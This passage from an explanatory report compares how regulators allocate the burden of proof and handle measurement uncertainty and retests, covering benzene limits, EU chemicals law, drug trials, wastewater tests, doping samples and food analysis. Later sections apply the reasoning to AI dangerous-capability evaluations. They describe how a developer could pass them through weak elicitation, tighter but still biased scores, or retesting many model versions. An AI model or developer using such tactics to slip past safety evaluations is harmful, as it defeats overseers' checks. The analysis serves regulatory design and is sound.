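For permits and licences, his analysis comes much closer to the cost rule, because the authority is deciding directly whether something may happen. Suppose a product brings an average benefit B whether or not it is harmful, and a harmful one also causes damage H. Refusing a safe product loses B, and approving a harmful one causes a net loss of H − B. The authority should refuse approval when the probability of harm exceeds B/H. If the possible damage is 20 times the benefit, the threshold is 5%. A drug with a large benefit has a higher threshold, which is why doctors accept side effects in a cancer treatment that they would not accept in a cold remedy.

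### Benzene and the burden of justifying a limit

An authority may have to prove that a limit is needed before it can enforce it. In the late 1970s, OSHA tried to lower the American workplace limit for benzene, an industrial chemical, from 10 to 1 part per million. Benzene causes leukaemia at high exposures, but OSHA had little evidence about exposures of 10 parts per million or less. Its policy was to presume that no level of a carcinogen is safe unless somebody proved otherwise, and to set the limit as low as industry could manage.

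In 1980 the U.S. Supreme Court rejected the new limit by five votes to four. The main opinion held that OSHA first had to find a significant risk at existing exposures, and could not make industry prove that a safe level existed. Three justices said OSHA had to show that such a risk was more likely than not. They noted that Congress had sometimes put the burden on industry for toxic substances but had not done so in this law.

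OSHA could meet the burden without scientific certainty, using cautious assumptions that reputable scientists supported, even at the risk of protecting workers too much. The opinion suggested that a one in a billion chance of death was clearly insignificant, while a reasonable person might consider one in a thousand significant. An industry witness had estimated at most two deaths every six years among 30,000 workers, or a risk of up to about one in 2,000 over a 45-year working life. OSHA might have been able to defend its limit using that estimate, but it had rejected the estimate and argued that no precise figure was possible.

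The ruling affected other dusts and chemicals. In 1985 OSHA found too little evidence of a significant risk in cottonseed oil mills to justify lower exposure limits there, according to a U.S. Department of Justice brief. Medical experts agreed that the dust had some biological effect and unanimously recommended health checks for the workers, partly to gather the missing evidence.

American employers get the benefit of the doubt twice, because OSHA has to show that a limit is needed and an inspector then has to prove that an employer exceeded it. This isn't the double allowance for a single measurement error that ISO warns against, because the two doubts are about different things. In both cases, though, workers bear the remaining risk.

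### "No data, no market" and the Pfizer ruling

EU chemicals law keeps a substance off the market when the required safety data are missing, whereas in the benzene case a lack of data left the old limit in place. Under REACH, a 2006 regulation, a company that makes or imports at least a tonne of a substance a year must register it and supply safety data. The article that bars the sale of unregistered substances is headed "No data, no market".

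REACH, the EU's chemicals regulation, requires companies to supply information about a substance to register it. Unlike drug approval, registration doesn't mean that an authority has found the substance safe. If officials later want to restrict it, they generally have to show an unacceptable risk. In legal terms, the company has the burden of producing evidence, but much of the burden of persuasion stays with the authorities. For some especially hazardous substances, REACH also requires companies to justify continued use.

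EU pesticide law puts the burden of proof on different parties at different stages. A manufacturer seeking approval for an active ingredient must establish that the ingredient has no harmful effect on health. Once farmers are using the pesticide, a food inspector who wants to reject a crop must find residue at more than twice the legal limit.

Authorities may also act before the evidence is complete. The EU banned certain antibiotics in animal feed out of concern that bacteria would become resistant and that the resistance would spread to people. Pfizer, which made one of the antibiotics, argued that the authorities had assessed the risk wrongly and misapplied the precautionary principle, which permits protective measures while scientists are still uncertain. The EU's Court of First Instance rejected all of the company's claims in September 2002 (UNEP, 2002). The judgment upheld the ban and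 set out conditions for precautionary measures, according to a press release from the Court of Justice of the European Union.

One condition was a scientific risk assessment by independent experts. The case note *Precautionary Principle* explains that the court accepted a full assessment may be impossible when data are lacking. Even then, the authority must base its decision on the best available evidence, and a purely hypothetical risk isn't enough.

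The American and European cases differ more in the standard of proof than in who bore the burden. Like OSHA, the European authorities needed evidence before they could act, but they could ban the antibiotic on a plausible and documented risk without showing that it was more likely than not. OSHA was allowed cautious assumptions, which narrows the difference. A presumption that a product is dangerous until its maker proves otherwise, such as the one for new drugs, goes much further than either ruling.

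### The six fields compared

The last column of the next table gives the error each rule treats as worse, which may not be the one that does more harm. Workplace exposure has two rows because inspectors and employers follow different rules.

| Field | Who tests | Who must prove | Allowance | Punishes or permits | Costlier error, judging by the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drink-driving (England and Wales, breath) | Police | Prosecution | 5 µg on a limit of 35, for the driver | Punishes | Wrongful finding |
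| Anti-doping (threshold substances) | Accredited laboratory | Sports authority | 1.645 × the largest permitted u, rounded up, for the athlete | Punishes | Wrongful finding |
| Food (most pesticides) | Official laboratory | Food authority | 50% of the reading, for the trader | Removes goods from sale, may punish | Wrongful finding, less so for acute hazards |
| Vehicle emissions (road test for NOx) | Manufacturer or test body | Manufacturer seeks approval, but doubt helps it | 110% of the limit at first, later 43%, then 10% | Permits | Wrongful refusal |
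| Workplace (US inspection) | Inspector | Inspector | 1.645 × u, at least 8% of the limit, for the employer | Punishes | Wrongful finding |
| Workplace (European standard) | Employer | Employer | Margin for 70% confidence, against the employer | Allows work to continue without new controls | Missed breach |
| Drugs (diabetes, 2008 to 2020) | Company | Company | 1.96 × u on a logarithmic scale, against the company | Permits | Missed harm |

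Speeding follows the same pattern as drink-driving. In most of the cases in the table, doubt favours the regulated party when the authority is punishing past conduct, and counts against that party when it is seeking permission for something new.

The harm done by each kind of error can explain this difference. A conviction or a doping ban damages a person's reputation and takes away a licence or a career, and a later correction may not undo that. A company that fails to get approval can usually collect more data and apply again. The harm from a missed breach also differs, because failing to prosecute at 38 µg lets one driver go, whereas a harmful drug may reach a million patients before anybody notices.

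Food is a mixed case. Stopping a shipment at the border resembles refusing permission to sell it, but the trader also loses goods that already exist and may face a penalty. Kaplow notes that many decisions, such as revoking a licence, both punish past behaviour and prevent future harm. The acute-hazard exception fits the cost rule well because it reduces the trader's allowance when the food could make somebody ill.

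Vehicle approval is an exception to the pattern. The measurement margin helps the manufacturer, even though the manufacturer is asking for permission to sell a new model and a car that emits too much could be sold in large numbers. A model that emits 100 mg/km of NOx instead of 80 releases an extra 300 grams per car in a year of 15,000 km. If the manufacturer sells 100,000 of them, one wrong approval adds 30 tonnes of NOx a year, a much larger mistake than an inspector missing a single overloaded lorry.

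The better defence of the margin is that a small excess of NOx does limited harm per car and that regulators can test cars again after approval. That would justify a margin matched to instrument error, but not the original 110%. The expense of refusing approval is a weaker defence. A manufacturer may have to redesign a model that in fact complies, but refusing approval is also very expensive for drugs, and the FDA still puts the burden on the company.

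The history of the road test is a more convincing explanation. Most diesels on sale exceeded the limit when the Commission introduced the test, and a strict rule would have kept many new models off the market. The benefit of the doubt went to an established industry that could show what refusal would cost it, while the harm from excess NOx was spread over millions of people. Whether a decision punishes or permits is therefore a good guide to who gets the benefit of the doubt, but a less reliable one when many existing products would fail.

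## How each rule rewards better or worse measurement

So far this report has treated the standard uncertainty, u, as a fixed property of the instrument or laboratory. But a company that tests its own product can often choose how precise the test is, and the decision rule affects which choice benefits the company.

Suppose the limit is again 100, with an allowance of 1.645u, and u rises from 5 to 10. Under a proof-of-breach rule, the decision limit rises from 108.2 to 116.5, so the company can have higher readings without consequences. Under a proof-of-compliance rule, the highest passing reading falls from 91.8 to 83.6. The table gives the chance of an adverse result for a company in breach (true value 110) and for one that complies (true value 90).

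| Rule | True value 110, u = 5 | True value 110, u = 10 | True value 90, u = 5 | True value 90, u = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proof of breach | 64% | 26% | 0.01% | 0.4% |
| Face value | 98% | 84% | 2% | 16% |
| Proof of compliance | 99.99% | 99.6% | 36% | 74% |

Under proof of breach, the company at 110 more than halves its risk of being found in breach by using the worse instrument. The company at 90 gains nothing from imprecision under any rule, so only companies that are over the limit, or fear they may be, benefit from measuring badly. Under proof of compliance, the company at 90 has a strong reason to buy the better instrument, which raises its chance of passing from 26% to 64%. The company at 110 still does slightly better with the worse one, but random error alone cannot raise its chance of passing above 5%.

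Proof of breach gives regulated parties an incentive to measure less precisely only if the allowance grows with the measurement uncertainty, u, and they can influence u. Drivers don't choose the breath instrument the police use, but factories that discharge wastewater, drug companies and AI developers usually run or commission their own tests.

### A toxicity test that penalised precision

American factories and sewage works need a permit to discharge wastewater into rivers. Some permits require laboratory tests that compare the survival, growth or reproduction of water fleas or fish in diluted wastewater with that of a control group. Traditionally, the wastewater counts as toxic if the animals do significantly worse than the controls. This is a proof-of-breach rule with a limit of zero difference.

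The US Environmental Protection Agency wrote in its *National Pollutant Discharge Elimination System Test of Significant Toxicity Technical Document* (2010) that under the traditional test, a permit holder has "no incentive to generate more precise data" and is even at a disadvantage if its data are precise. Noisy data can hide a large effect, while very precise data can reveal an effect too small to matter.

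EPA therefore offered an alternative that presumes the wastewater is toxic until the data show otherwise. In tests of long-term effects, the laboratory has to show that the animals score above 75% of the control average. EPA accepts a 5% to 25% chance, depending on the species, that wastewater with an effect of exactly 25% will pass. The chance is 20% for water fleas.

Suppose water fleas in the control group average 20 offspring each. The table gives the chance that a laboratory declares wastewater toxic if the wastewater truly reduces that average by 10%, a small enough effect that EPA wants the wastewater to pass, or by 25%. The calculation treats group averages as normally distributed.

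| Standard deviation between fleas, and fleas per group | Traditional test, 10% effect | Reversed test, 10% effect | Traditional test, 25% effect | Reversed test, 25% effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 offspring, 10 fleas | 18% | 34% | 59% | 80% |
| 3 offspring, 10 fleas | 44% | 5% | 98% | 80% |
| 3 offspring, 20 fleas | 68% | 0.3% | over 99.9% | 80% |

A permit holder whose wastewater has a 10% effect is most likely to pass the traditional test with few water fleas and highly variable results, while more fleas and careful laboratory work improve its chances under the reversed test. EPA's training course, *Module 6* (2024), still presents the reversed test as an incentive to produce good data.

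The table also supports an objection to the reversed test. *EPA's New Test for Significant Toxicity (TST) Increases the Risk of False*, a conference paper on sewage works, argues that the test causes more false failures when the animals vary a lot. In the table, a third of acceptable samples fail with the more variable fleas. The permit holder can reduce that risk by paying for more fleas, but this may be harder for a small sewage works than for a chemical company.

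### Screening out applicants who know their product is poor

Economists have studied a related choice, whether to take the test at all. Bates, Jordan and colleagues (2022), in *Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing*, give the example of a company that can run a drug trial for $10 million. The regulator's test approves 5% of ineffective drugs and 80% of effective ones. If the company knows its drug is ineffective and approval would bring in $100 million, its expected profit is

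0.05 × $100 million − $10 million = −$5 million,

so it doesn't run the trial. If approval would bring in $1 billion, the expected profit is $40 million, and the trial is worth a gamble. With 20 ineffective drugs for every effective one, and all of them tested, 56% of approved drugs would be ineffective. The regulator can deter the gamble by cutting the chance of approving an ineffective drug to 0.5%, which turns the $40 million gain into a $5 million loss.

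An applicant with a poor product won't apply if its chance of approval is lower than the cost of the test divided by the profit from approval. *An economic theory of statistical testing* (Tetenov, 2016) derives this ratio as the significance level a regulator should use. The paper assumes that applicants know how good their product is and care only about average profit. It also assumes that the regulator announces its rule in advance, keeps to it, and knows the cost, the profit and how the data are distributed. The regulator doesn't need to know how many potential applicants have poor products, because the rule deters all of them. A stricter test would therefore deter no more of them, and it would reject more good products.

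In a later lecture, *Statistical decision theory with economic incentives* (2017), Tetenov put the average cost of final-stage trials at $119.2 million and the average profit from an approved drug at $802 million, which gives a level of 14.9%. For a drug in the top tenth by sales, the level is 2.7%. He had no profit data for individual drugs, so he used average research spending per approved drug instead. He also found that a regulator with reliable information about its applicants should be somewhat more lenient, accepting a few slightly harmful products so that more good ones pass.

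The American drug rules deter most such gambles, according to Bates and colleagues, who assume that the final trials cost $50 million in total. If the FDA requires two successful trials, a placebo has a 0.0625% chance of approval, and testing it pays only if approval is worth more than $80 billion. If the FDA requires one strict trial, the chance rises to 0.5% and the threshold falls to $10 billion. If one success in two ordinary trials is enough, the threshold is about $1 billion. The last rule is looser than normal FDA practice, but the agency approved the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab after one successful trial and one unsuccessful one.

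An applicant with an ineffective drug would prefer a cheaper, less precise trial, because its drug has the same 5% chance of passing in a small trial as in a large one. If the company in the first example could run a valid trial for $2 million instead of $10 million, its expected $5 million loss would become a $3 million gain. An effective drug is more likely to fail in a small trial, so its maker has a reason to pay for a bigger one.

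Testing several outcomes in one trial can have a similar effect. If success on any of ten independent outcomes is enough for approval, an ineffective drug has a 40% chance of passing, and the original $10 million trial has an expected profit of $30 million. In *A model of multiple hypothesis testing*, Viviano, Wüthrich and Niehaus conclude that regulators should correct for multiple testing to the extent that extra outcomes don't raise the cost of research.

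Bates and colleagues propose capping a company's profits according to the evidence from its trial. The company chooses how to score the trial, but the score must be an e-value, meaning that it is never negative and averages at most 1 if the product is ineffective. The company may then earn up to the trial's cost multiplied by the score. For a $10 million trial, choosing a 5% test would allow profits of up to $200 million, and choosing a 1% test would allow up to $1 billion. An ineffective product would earn no more than the trial's cost on average.

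*Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) points out that under ordinary approval, a company that gambles successfully can earn as much as the market allows, however weak its evidence. The scheme addresses this weakness, but the FDA would need new powers to apply it because the agency doesn't control drug companies' profits. Later, *Sharp Results for Hypothesis Testing with Risk-Sensitive Agents* (2024) extended the theory to applicants who care about risk, and *Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation* (2026) extended it to trials that adapt as data arrive.

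*Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (2026) applies the same reasoning to AI. If developers know how often a test wrongly passes a bad model, they may train and submit many borderline or bad models whenever they expect to profit. Deterring them is especially difficult when tests are cheap. If a test cost $1 million and approval was worth $1 billion, the chance of passing a bad model would have to be below 0.1% to deter them.

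### Strict standards and abandoned research

A stricter standard can also lead companies to collect less evidence. *Research and the Approval Process* (Henry and Ottaviani, 2019) considers a company and a regulator that start with the same opinion of a product. The company pays for research as it goes along, publishes every result and profits from approval whether the product is good or bad. It stops when the evidence is either good enough for approval or too poor to justify the cost of more research.

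They compare three arrangements:

- The company makes a single take-it-or-leave-it request. The regulator approves if the expected benefit at least equals the expected harm. If a bad product does four times as much harm as a good one does good, the product must be at least 80% likely to be good.
- The regulator can always ask for more research. Since it doesn't pay for the research, it demands more than 80%, and the company gives up sooner when early results are poor.
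- The regulator commits to a standard in advance. It chooses a lower one than in the second arrangement, to keep the company from giving up too soon, and both sides are better off.

If research were free and delay did no harm, the third arrangement would be ideal and the first would let through too many bad products. When research is expensive or delay is harmful, the first can be better for society because companies abandon fewer good products. This is a reason for regulators to fix the standard of proof before testing begins and to consider what the tests cost. However, the model assumes that a company can choose whether to buy more data but can't make the data worse or hide them.

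### Errors that all favour a pass

More precise measurement helps an applicant with a good product, but only if the errors are as likely to be too high as too low. Patients who stop taking a drug during a trial, for example, make both its benefit and its harm look smaller. This hurts the company in a trial meant to show that the drug works, but helps it in a trial meant to rule out harm.

Suppose a diabetes drug raises the risk of a heart attack by half, a ratio of 1.5, and the company has to rule out a ratio of 1.3. With 611 events and every patient taking the drug, the company has about a 1 in 10,000 chance of passing. If half the patients stop taking it immediately and their risk returns to normal, the average ratio falls to 1.25 and the chance of passing rises to 7%. If three quarters stop, the ratio is about 1.13 and the chance is 43%. Collecting 2,000 events would then raise the chance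 to 90%, because a larger trial measures the misleading ratio more precisely.

Careless recording can do the same. If 3% of the control group and 4.5% of the drug group have a heart attack, the ratio is 1.5. If doctors also record false heart attacks in 3% of each group, the figures become 6% and 7.5%, and the ratio falls to 1.25. Missing the same share of real heart attacks in both groups leaves the ratio unchanged but reduces the number of events, which makes it harder for the company to pass.

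Tests for dangerous abilities in AI models have the same problem. Scores depend on elicitation, meaning the prompting, tools and training that testers use to bring out what a model can do. Poor elicitation lowers the score, and the developer needs a low score to pass. Suppose the limit is 100 and a model would score 110 with good elicitation but averages 95 with poor elicitation. Under a proof-of-compliance rule with u = 5, it has a 26% chance of passing. If the developer adds test questions until u is 1, without improving elicitation, the highest passing score rises from 91.8 to 98.4, and the model passes more than 99.9% of the time.

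If the developer estimates the standard uncertainty, u, from repeated runs with the same poor elicitation, u doesn't reflect this fault. The economic models don't cover it either. Bates and colleagues assume that the applicant takes no hidden action that affects the result, and in Tetenov's model the regulator knows how the data relate to the product's quality.

### Evidence that companies act on these incentives

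*Strategic Hypothesis Testing* (Hossain, Chen and Chen, 2025) models how applicants respond to the approval threshold and reports that public data on drug approvals support the model. The model covers which products companies submit and what they report, so this support doesn't show that companies make their measurements worse on purpose.

The diabetes trials are the best example of companies paying for precision once they have the burden of proof. For the three drugs that the FDA reviewed in 2008, the later trials recorded more than 30 times as many cardiovascular events as the earlier ones. But the companies may have run small trials at first because nobody had asked for larger ones, rather than to hide a risk.

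For wastewater, EPA derived the incentive from the statistics. Its research also found that laboratories differ substantially in precision, but skill could explain the differences as well as strategy could. Some official food laboratories may have understated their uncertainty, which is the opposite fault, but they work for the authority and had no reason to help traders.

The argument that imprecision is deliberate is therefore mostly theoretical. It would be stronger if there were evidence that a company had used an accurate test for its own decisions and a worse one for the regulator, or that laboratories had lost customers after improving their precision.

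### What each remedy fails to stop

The table gives the chance that an authority catches the company at 110 under different remedies. In the last column, u is 5 but readings are on average 15 units too low.

| Remedy | u = 5 | u = 10 | Readings 15 too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (proof of breach, allowance of 1.645u) | 64% | 26% | 0.4% |
| Cap of 7 on u | 64% | Test not allowed | 0.4% |
| Fixed allowance of 8.2 | 64% | 57% | 0.4% |
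| Fixed allowance after a scheduled cut to 4.1 | 88% | 72% | 3% |
| Required minimum sensitivity | 64% | 26% | Test not allowed |
| Moving the burden to the company | 99.99% | 99.6% | 74% |

A cap on uncertainty, such as the one for metals in food, excludes the worst tests, but a company can still choose a test with as much uncertainty as the cap allows. With u at the cap of 7, the company at 110 is caught only 41% of the time.

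A fixed allowance, like those for doping and pesticides, removes most of the reward for imprecision. It also makes imprecision risky for companies that comply. For a company at 95, doubling u raises the chance of a wrongful finding from 0.4% to 9%. But the authority still misses most breaches smaller than the allowance, even if laboratories improve.

Scheduled cuts to the allowance address that problem by giving laboratories a deadline. If the instruments don't improve in time, companies that comply are more likely to be wrongly found over the limit. With an allowance of 4.1 and u still at 5, the chance is 21% for a company exactly at the limit. Basing each cut on measured performance, as the JRC reviews of road tests did, reduces this risk but gives companies that supply the data a reason to hide improvements.

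A minimum sensitivity requirement rules out tests that could not detect a breach. EPA's *National Pollutant Discharge Elimination System (NPDES)* (2014) required permit holders to use "sufficiently sensitive" methods for chemicals in wastewater. Some states had set mercury limits below what older approved methods could detect, so a laboratory using one of those methods might find no mercury in water that exceeded the limit. EPA wrote that it had not expected applicants to choose a method that masked a pollutant when a better one was available. This statement gives a reason for the requirement but doesn't show that any applicant had deliberately chosen such a method.

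Under the rule, a method generally qualifies if it can measure down to the limit. If no approved method can, the laboratory must use the most sensitive one, which may still miss a breach. EPA allows exceptions for wastewater that interferes with the analysis if the permit holder shows that it made a reasonable effort to solve the problem. The rule depends on a list of approved methods with known sensitivity and doesn't cover the tests on fleas and fish. Even a sensitive method can give a low reading if a laboratory uses it carelessly.

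Moving the burden of proof gives compliant companies the strongest reason to measure well, but they must pay for the extra precision, and the rule still rewards errors that favour a pass. The 74% in the table falls to less than 0.1% if the company reduces u to 1 while its readings stay 15 units too low. A regulator that moves the burden therefore also needs to set a minimum sensitivity for the test and check that it can detect a known breach. Even then, a company could repeat a test until it passes.

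## Retests, split samples and counter-analysis

A company that is allowed to repeat a test until it passes can get around almost any decision limit. But an athlete or trader who can't request a second test has little protection against a laboratory's mistake. Rules on retesting therefore have to settle who may request another test, how many tests are allowed and which result counts.

A second test can expose a mix-up, such as a swapped label, if the laboratory uses a separately sealed sample. It can also expose contamination during the first analysis, and it reduces the effect of random error. But it can't correct an error that affects both tests alike. An instrument that reads 10% too high today will probably do so tomorrow, and two matching results may give false confidence. A sample that was contaminated before an official divided it will also produce two contaminated halves.

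### Two failures or three attempts

A compliant party with a 5% chance of failing one test has a 0.25% chance (0.05 × 0.05) of a wrongful finding if the authority acts only when two independent tests both fail. If one failure is enough, the chance is 9.75% (1 − 0.95²).

Two tests of the same sample are rarely independent. They may share a method, a calibration or an analyst, so part of the error is the same in both. The table shows the effect, assuming errors are normally distributed.

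| Share of the error variance common to both tests | Both tests fail | At least one test fails |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25% | 9.75% |
| Half | 1.2% | 8.8% |
| Four fifths | 2.5% | 7.5% |
| All | 5% | 5% |

Requiring two failed tests makes a wrongful finding 20 times less likely if the tests are independent, but only about four times less likely if they share half of their error variance. Requiring a second failure also lets more real breaches pass. With a limit of 100, a standard uncertainty (u) of 5 and a proof-of-breach rule, the authority catches a company with a true value of 110 64% of the time with one test, but only 41% of the time if two independent tests must both fail.

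Repeating a test makes a non-compliant product more likely to be accepted if one pass is enough. A product with a 5% chance of passing each test has a 14% chance of passing at least one of three, or 12% if half the error variance is shared by all three. The effect is much larger under a face-value rule, where a product with a true value of 105 has a 16% chance of passing a single test, a 40% chance of passing at least one of three, and an 82% chance of passing at least one of ten.

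### The doping B sample

Athletes' urine goes into two sealed bottles, and the laboratory tests the A bottle first. If the result is adverse, the athlete can ask for the B bottle to be tested, and the sports authority can order the test even if the athlete doesn't ask. Under the 2027 laboratory standard, the World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA) recommends testing the B bottle within a month.

The athlete and up to two representatives may watch the laboratory open the bottle, take portions for testing and reseal it. If they stay away, an independent witness checks the seal and the code. If the athlete or the witness refuses to sign because the seal looks broken or the code is wrong, the laboratory must stop and ask the authority for instructions.

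A negative B result makes the whole finding negative, so the rule requires two failed tests. The A result may still have been right, because some substances break down in storage, but the athlete gets the benefit of the doubt. The laboratory then has to investigate why the results differ.

The B sample must confirm different things for different substances. For salbutamol and other threshold substances the body doesn't produce, the laboratory only has to identify the drug again, not measure the amount. For substances the body does produce, such as growth hormone, the B reading must also exceed the decision limit, though it needn't match the A reading.

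An athlete with a true salbutamol level of exactly 1,000 ng/ml therefore has the same risk of an adverse result after the B test as after the A test, at most 2.3%. The B test protects this athlete from a swapped bottle but not from random error in the A measurement, because the drug really is in the urine.

The same laboratory normally tests both bottles, so a faulty reference material could affect both results. A B test also could not have helped Veerpalu with his main objection, which was to the decision limits themselves.

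If a stored sample was reported as negative, WADA and the sports authorities can reanalyse it as often as they like, including with newer methods. This catches drugs that earlier tests missed, but it also gives the authorities more than one attempt, which the athlete does not get.

### Second opinions on food

Under EU law, a food business can challenge an official test at its own expense. Article 35 of Regulation 2017/625 lets the business have another qualified expert review the records of the sampling and analysis. If the business requests it at the time of sampling, officials must take enough material for a second analysis, where this is "relevant, appropriate and technically feasible". It may not be feasible if the food spoils quickly. If a contaminant is unevenly spread, a clean second portion may be weak evidence that the first was clean.

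According to the European Commission's *Commission Notice on the Implementation of Regulation (EU) 2017/625* (2024), the right covers checks on whether goods comply with the law, such as tests for pesticide residues, but not other official work such as disease surveillance.

The Food Safety Authority of Ireland's *Guidance for Food Business Operators Supervised by the Health Service Executive* (2024) explains how this works in practice. When an officer takes a sample for a possible prosecution, the officer divides it into three roughly equal parts if that is practicable:

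- The official laboratory tests the enforcement sample.
- The business receives the defence sample and can send it to a laboratory of its choice.
- The officer keeps the referee sample for another official laboratory, in case a court or the business asks for a further analysis.

The business can request a review of the records within seven working days of learning the result. If it disputes the outcome, it has ten working days after the expert's opinion to ask another official laboratory to review the first analysis or test again. It pays for the expert and for both extra analyses.

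The official certificate stands as evidence until someone shows it is wrong. The authority still has to prove a breach, but a trader who suspects a mistake has to pay for tests to raise a doubt. For a small consignment, the tests could cost more than the goods. The authority can also act against a health risk without waiting for the second opinion.

For most pesticides, the 50% allowance already makes random error very unlikely to cause a legal lot to fail. The defence sample is therefore useful mainly for detecting mix-ups, contamination and bias in the official laboratory, and it can reveal bias only if the second laboratory doesn't share it.

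A manufacturer cannot use its right to a second analysis if nobody tells it that a sample exists. German officials took Plumrose sausages from shops six times between 1997 and 1999. Each time they left a second sample with the shop, but none reached Plumrose, and shops generally kept such samples for only a month. Laboratories found that the sausages were of lower quality than their name implied, and the authorities fined Joachim Steffensen, who supervised the company's products, 500 marks.

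In *Steffensen* (2003), the Court of Justice of the European Communities held that a manufacturer in this position could rely directly on the right to a second opinion in an earlier food directive. Germany and Denmark had argued that manufacturers could arrange by contract for shops to tell them about samples. The court rejected this argument because a right that depended on a private contract would not be guaranteed.

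The lack of a second sample did not automatically make the laboratory results inadmissible. The German court had to exclude them only if using them would make the hearing unfair. To decide this, it had to ask whether the evidence came from a technical field the judges didn't know, whether it was likely to dominate their view of the facts, and whether Steffensen still had a real opportunity to answer it. A missing second sample therefore doesn't always defeat the authority's case, but it may when the case depends on one laboratory result.

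### The British driver's blood option

British drivers used to have a right to replace a breath reading near the limit with a blood or urine test. When Parliament allowed breath readings as evidence in 1981, the police had used breath machines only for screening, and there were doubts about their reliability. Under section 8 of the *Road Traffic Act 1988*, a driver could ask for the replacement if the lower of the two breath readings was no more than 50 µg. If the driver then gave a blood or urine sample, neither breath reading could be used as evidence.

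A blood test could correct an error that a second breath test would repeat. The British limits assume that alcohol is 2,300 times as concentrated in blood as in breath, but the ratio varies between people. A driver with a ratio of 2,000 and a breath reading of 40 µg is over the breath limit but has 80 mg in the blood, exactly the blood limit. The UK Government's *Enforcement Procedures against Drink Drivers and Other Offenders* (2012) cites research that found about a quarter of offenders were worse off under the breath limit than under the blood limit. Prosecuting only at readings of 40 µg or more reduces that share to about 0.5%.

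The government nevertheless proposed to abolish the option, partly because of delays. Most arrested drivers' alcohol levels are falling by the time a doctor arrives. At a typical rate of 15 mg an hour, a driver with 91 mg in the blood would drop below 80 mg in about 45 minutes. Earlier research had found that about a quarter of replacement samples were below the limit, though almost all of those drivers would have been over it at the time of the breath test. An accurate replacement result below the limit therefore did not necessarily show that the breath reading was wrong.

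The government also argued that breath machines had proved reliable over 30 years, and that suspects who knew about the option had an advantage over those who didn't. It added that blood tests cost the police money, and that having to take drivers to a police station for them would undermine the use of portable breath machines. The option ended in 2015.

Figures from Devon and Cornwall weaken the argument about delay. The main custody centres there had medical staff on site, and almost all replacement samples were over the limit. Prompt blood tests would therefore have let few guilty drivers escape, but the option of a replacement sample was probably also protecting very few innocent ones.

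### Testing drugs until they pass

A drug manufacturer tests its own batches before selling them, so it has a reason and an opportunity to repeat a failed test. In 1992 the American government asked a court to restrict the generic drug maker Barr Laboratories, partly because of how the company handled failing results. The government argued that a single unexplained failing result was enough to fail a batch, while Barr argued that a batch failed only if further tests confirmed the result.

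The judge accepted neither view in *United States of America v. Barr Laboratories Inc* (US District Court for the District of New Jersey, 1993). After a failing result, the analyst and a supervisor must first review the calculations, the procedure and the instrument. If they find a laboratory error, a retest replaces the first result. If the fault arose in manufacturing, the first result is genuine and retesting cannot save the batch. If they find no cause, the company may test more extensively, but only up to an end point it set in advance. If the results are still unsatisfactory then, it must reject the batch.

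Relying on an inspector's testimony, the court thought that three passes out of four tests or five out of six could not overcome an unexplained failure, but that seven out of eight possibly could. It didn't set a required number of retests. If a batch is exactly at the limit and passes half the time, then after one failure it has a 12.5% chance of passing the next three tests and a 0.8% chance of passing the next seven.

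The government's rule would have caused many wrongful rejections. If a company runs 20 tests on each batch and each test has a 1% chance of a false failure, 18% of good batches will fail at least one test. The judge called it "extreme" to reject a batch because one tablet in a million tested failed.

FDA's *Investigating Out-of-Specification (OOS) Test Results for Pharmaceutical Production* (2006) calls repeating tests until one passes "testing into compliance" and condemns it as unscientific. In its example of an acceptable release, a drug must contain 90% to 110% of the labelled amount. The first test returns 89.5%, and seven retests return between 98.8% and 99.1%. If a full investigation finds no fault in the laboratory or the factory, the company may conclude that the first result was wrong and release the drug, but it must still report that result. In 2022 FDA updated the guidance's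 terminology and clarified its advice on outliers and averages.

An article in BioPharm International argues that the court's "peculiar" conclusions and the FDA's response turned a minor quality control problem into a major one, but it still treats accepting a batch on one passing result as the most significant abuse of statistics in this area.

### What to settle before the first test

A company has to fix the number of tests beforehand, because if it can stop whenever it likes, it will tend to stop after a pass. The FDA says the number may depend on how variable the method is, but not on the results. The company also has to record every result. Otherwise a regulator can't distinguish a product that passed its only test from one that passed only the last of ten. A later consent order required Barr to report every failing result for the products it brought back to market, according to Pink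 Sheet's *Barr Labs Out-of-Spec Test Results for All Reintroduced Products Must Be Reported*.

The rules must also specify which result counts. Suppose a regulator requires proof of compliance with a limit of 100, and the standard uncertainty u is 5. With a single test, the highest passing reading is 91.8, which gives a product exactly at the limit a 5% chance of passing. If the company may test three times and the best result counts, the highest passing reading has to fall to 89.4 to keep that chance at 5%. If the average counts, it can rise to 95.3, because the standard uncertainty of an average of three independent readings is only 2.9. A product with a true value of 90 passes 97% of the time under the averaging rule, 84% under the best-of-three rule and 64% with a single test.

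Averaging is safe only if the company planned it from the start and reports the individual readings. The FDA gives two examples for a drug with a lower limit of 90%. Readings of 89, 90 and 91 average 90 and tend to confirm the initial failure. Readings of 80, 85 and 105 also average 90, but they suggest that the test is unreliable.

### Contesting an AI evaluation

Testing an AI model doesn't use it up, so a developer can keep an exact copy for a second evaluator but can also test as often as it likes. Suppose it tests 20 versions of a model, each exactly at a dangerous-capability threshold and each with a 5% chance of passing. If the errors are independent, there is a 64% chance that at least one version passes, and the developer can release that one. Retesting a model after retraining it is legitimate, just as a drug maker may reprocess a batch, but the record should include the earlier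 failure.

A fair second evaluation would need the same version of the model. The product name isn't enough to identify the version, because developers can change a model or its safety filters without renaming it. The evaluators should also record the instructions, tools and computing budget they used. Otherwise a lower second score may come from a changed system, much as a late blood sample came from a driver who had begun to sober up.

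Keeping transcripts, the full records of what the model received and did during the test, would allow a review like the one food businesses can request. A reviewer could check whether a tool had broken, the model had refused the task or the scorer had rejected a correct answer. This could settle some disputes without another test.

The second evaluator would also need the same access as the first. If the first tested a version without safety refusals and the second could use only the public version, a low score from the second would not refute a high score from the first.

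Equal access still doesn't remove a bias that all the tests share, so one different and better test is more useful than several repeats. The model in the earlier example would score 110 with good elicitation but averages 95 with poor elicitation. When poorly elicited, it has a 26% chance of passing one test and a 59% chance of passing at least one of three. With good elicitation, its chance of passing a single test is about 0.01%.

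If one evaluator gets a model to complete a dangerous task and another doesn't, the higher score should normally govern, because the second result does not cancel the first. With two independent tests, this rule raises a compliant model's risk of failing from 5% to nearly 10%. The developer should therefore be able to overturn a high score by showing that it was wrong, for instance because the model had seen the answers in training.

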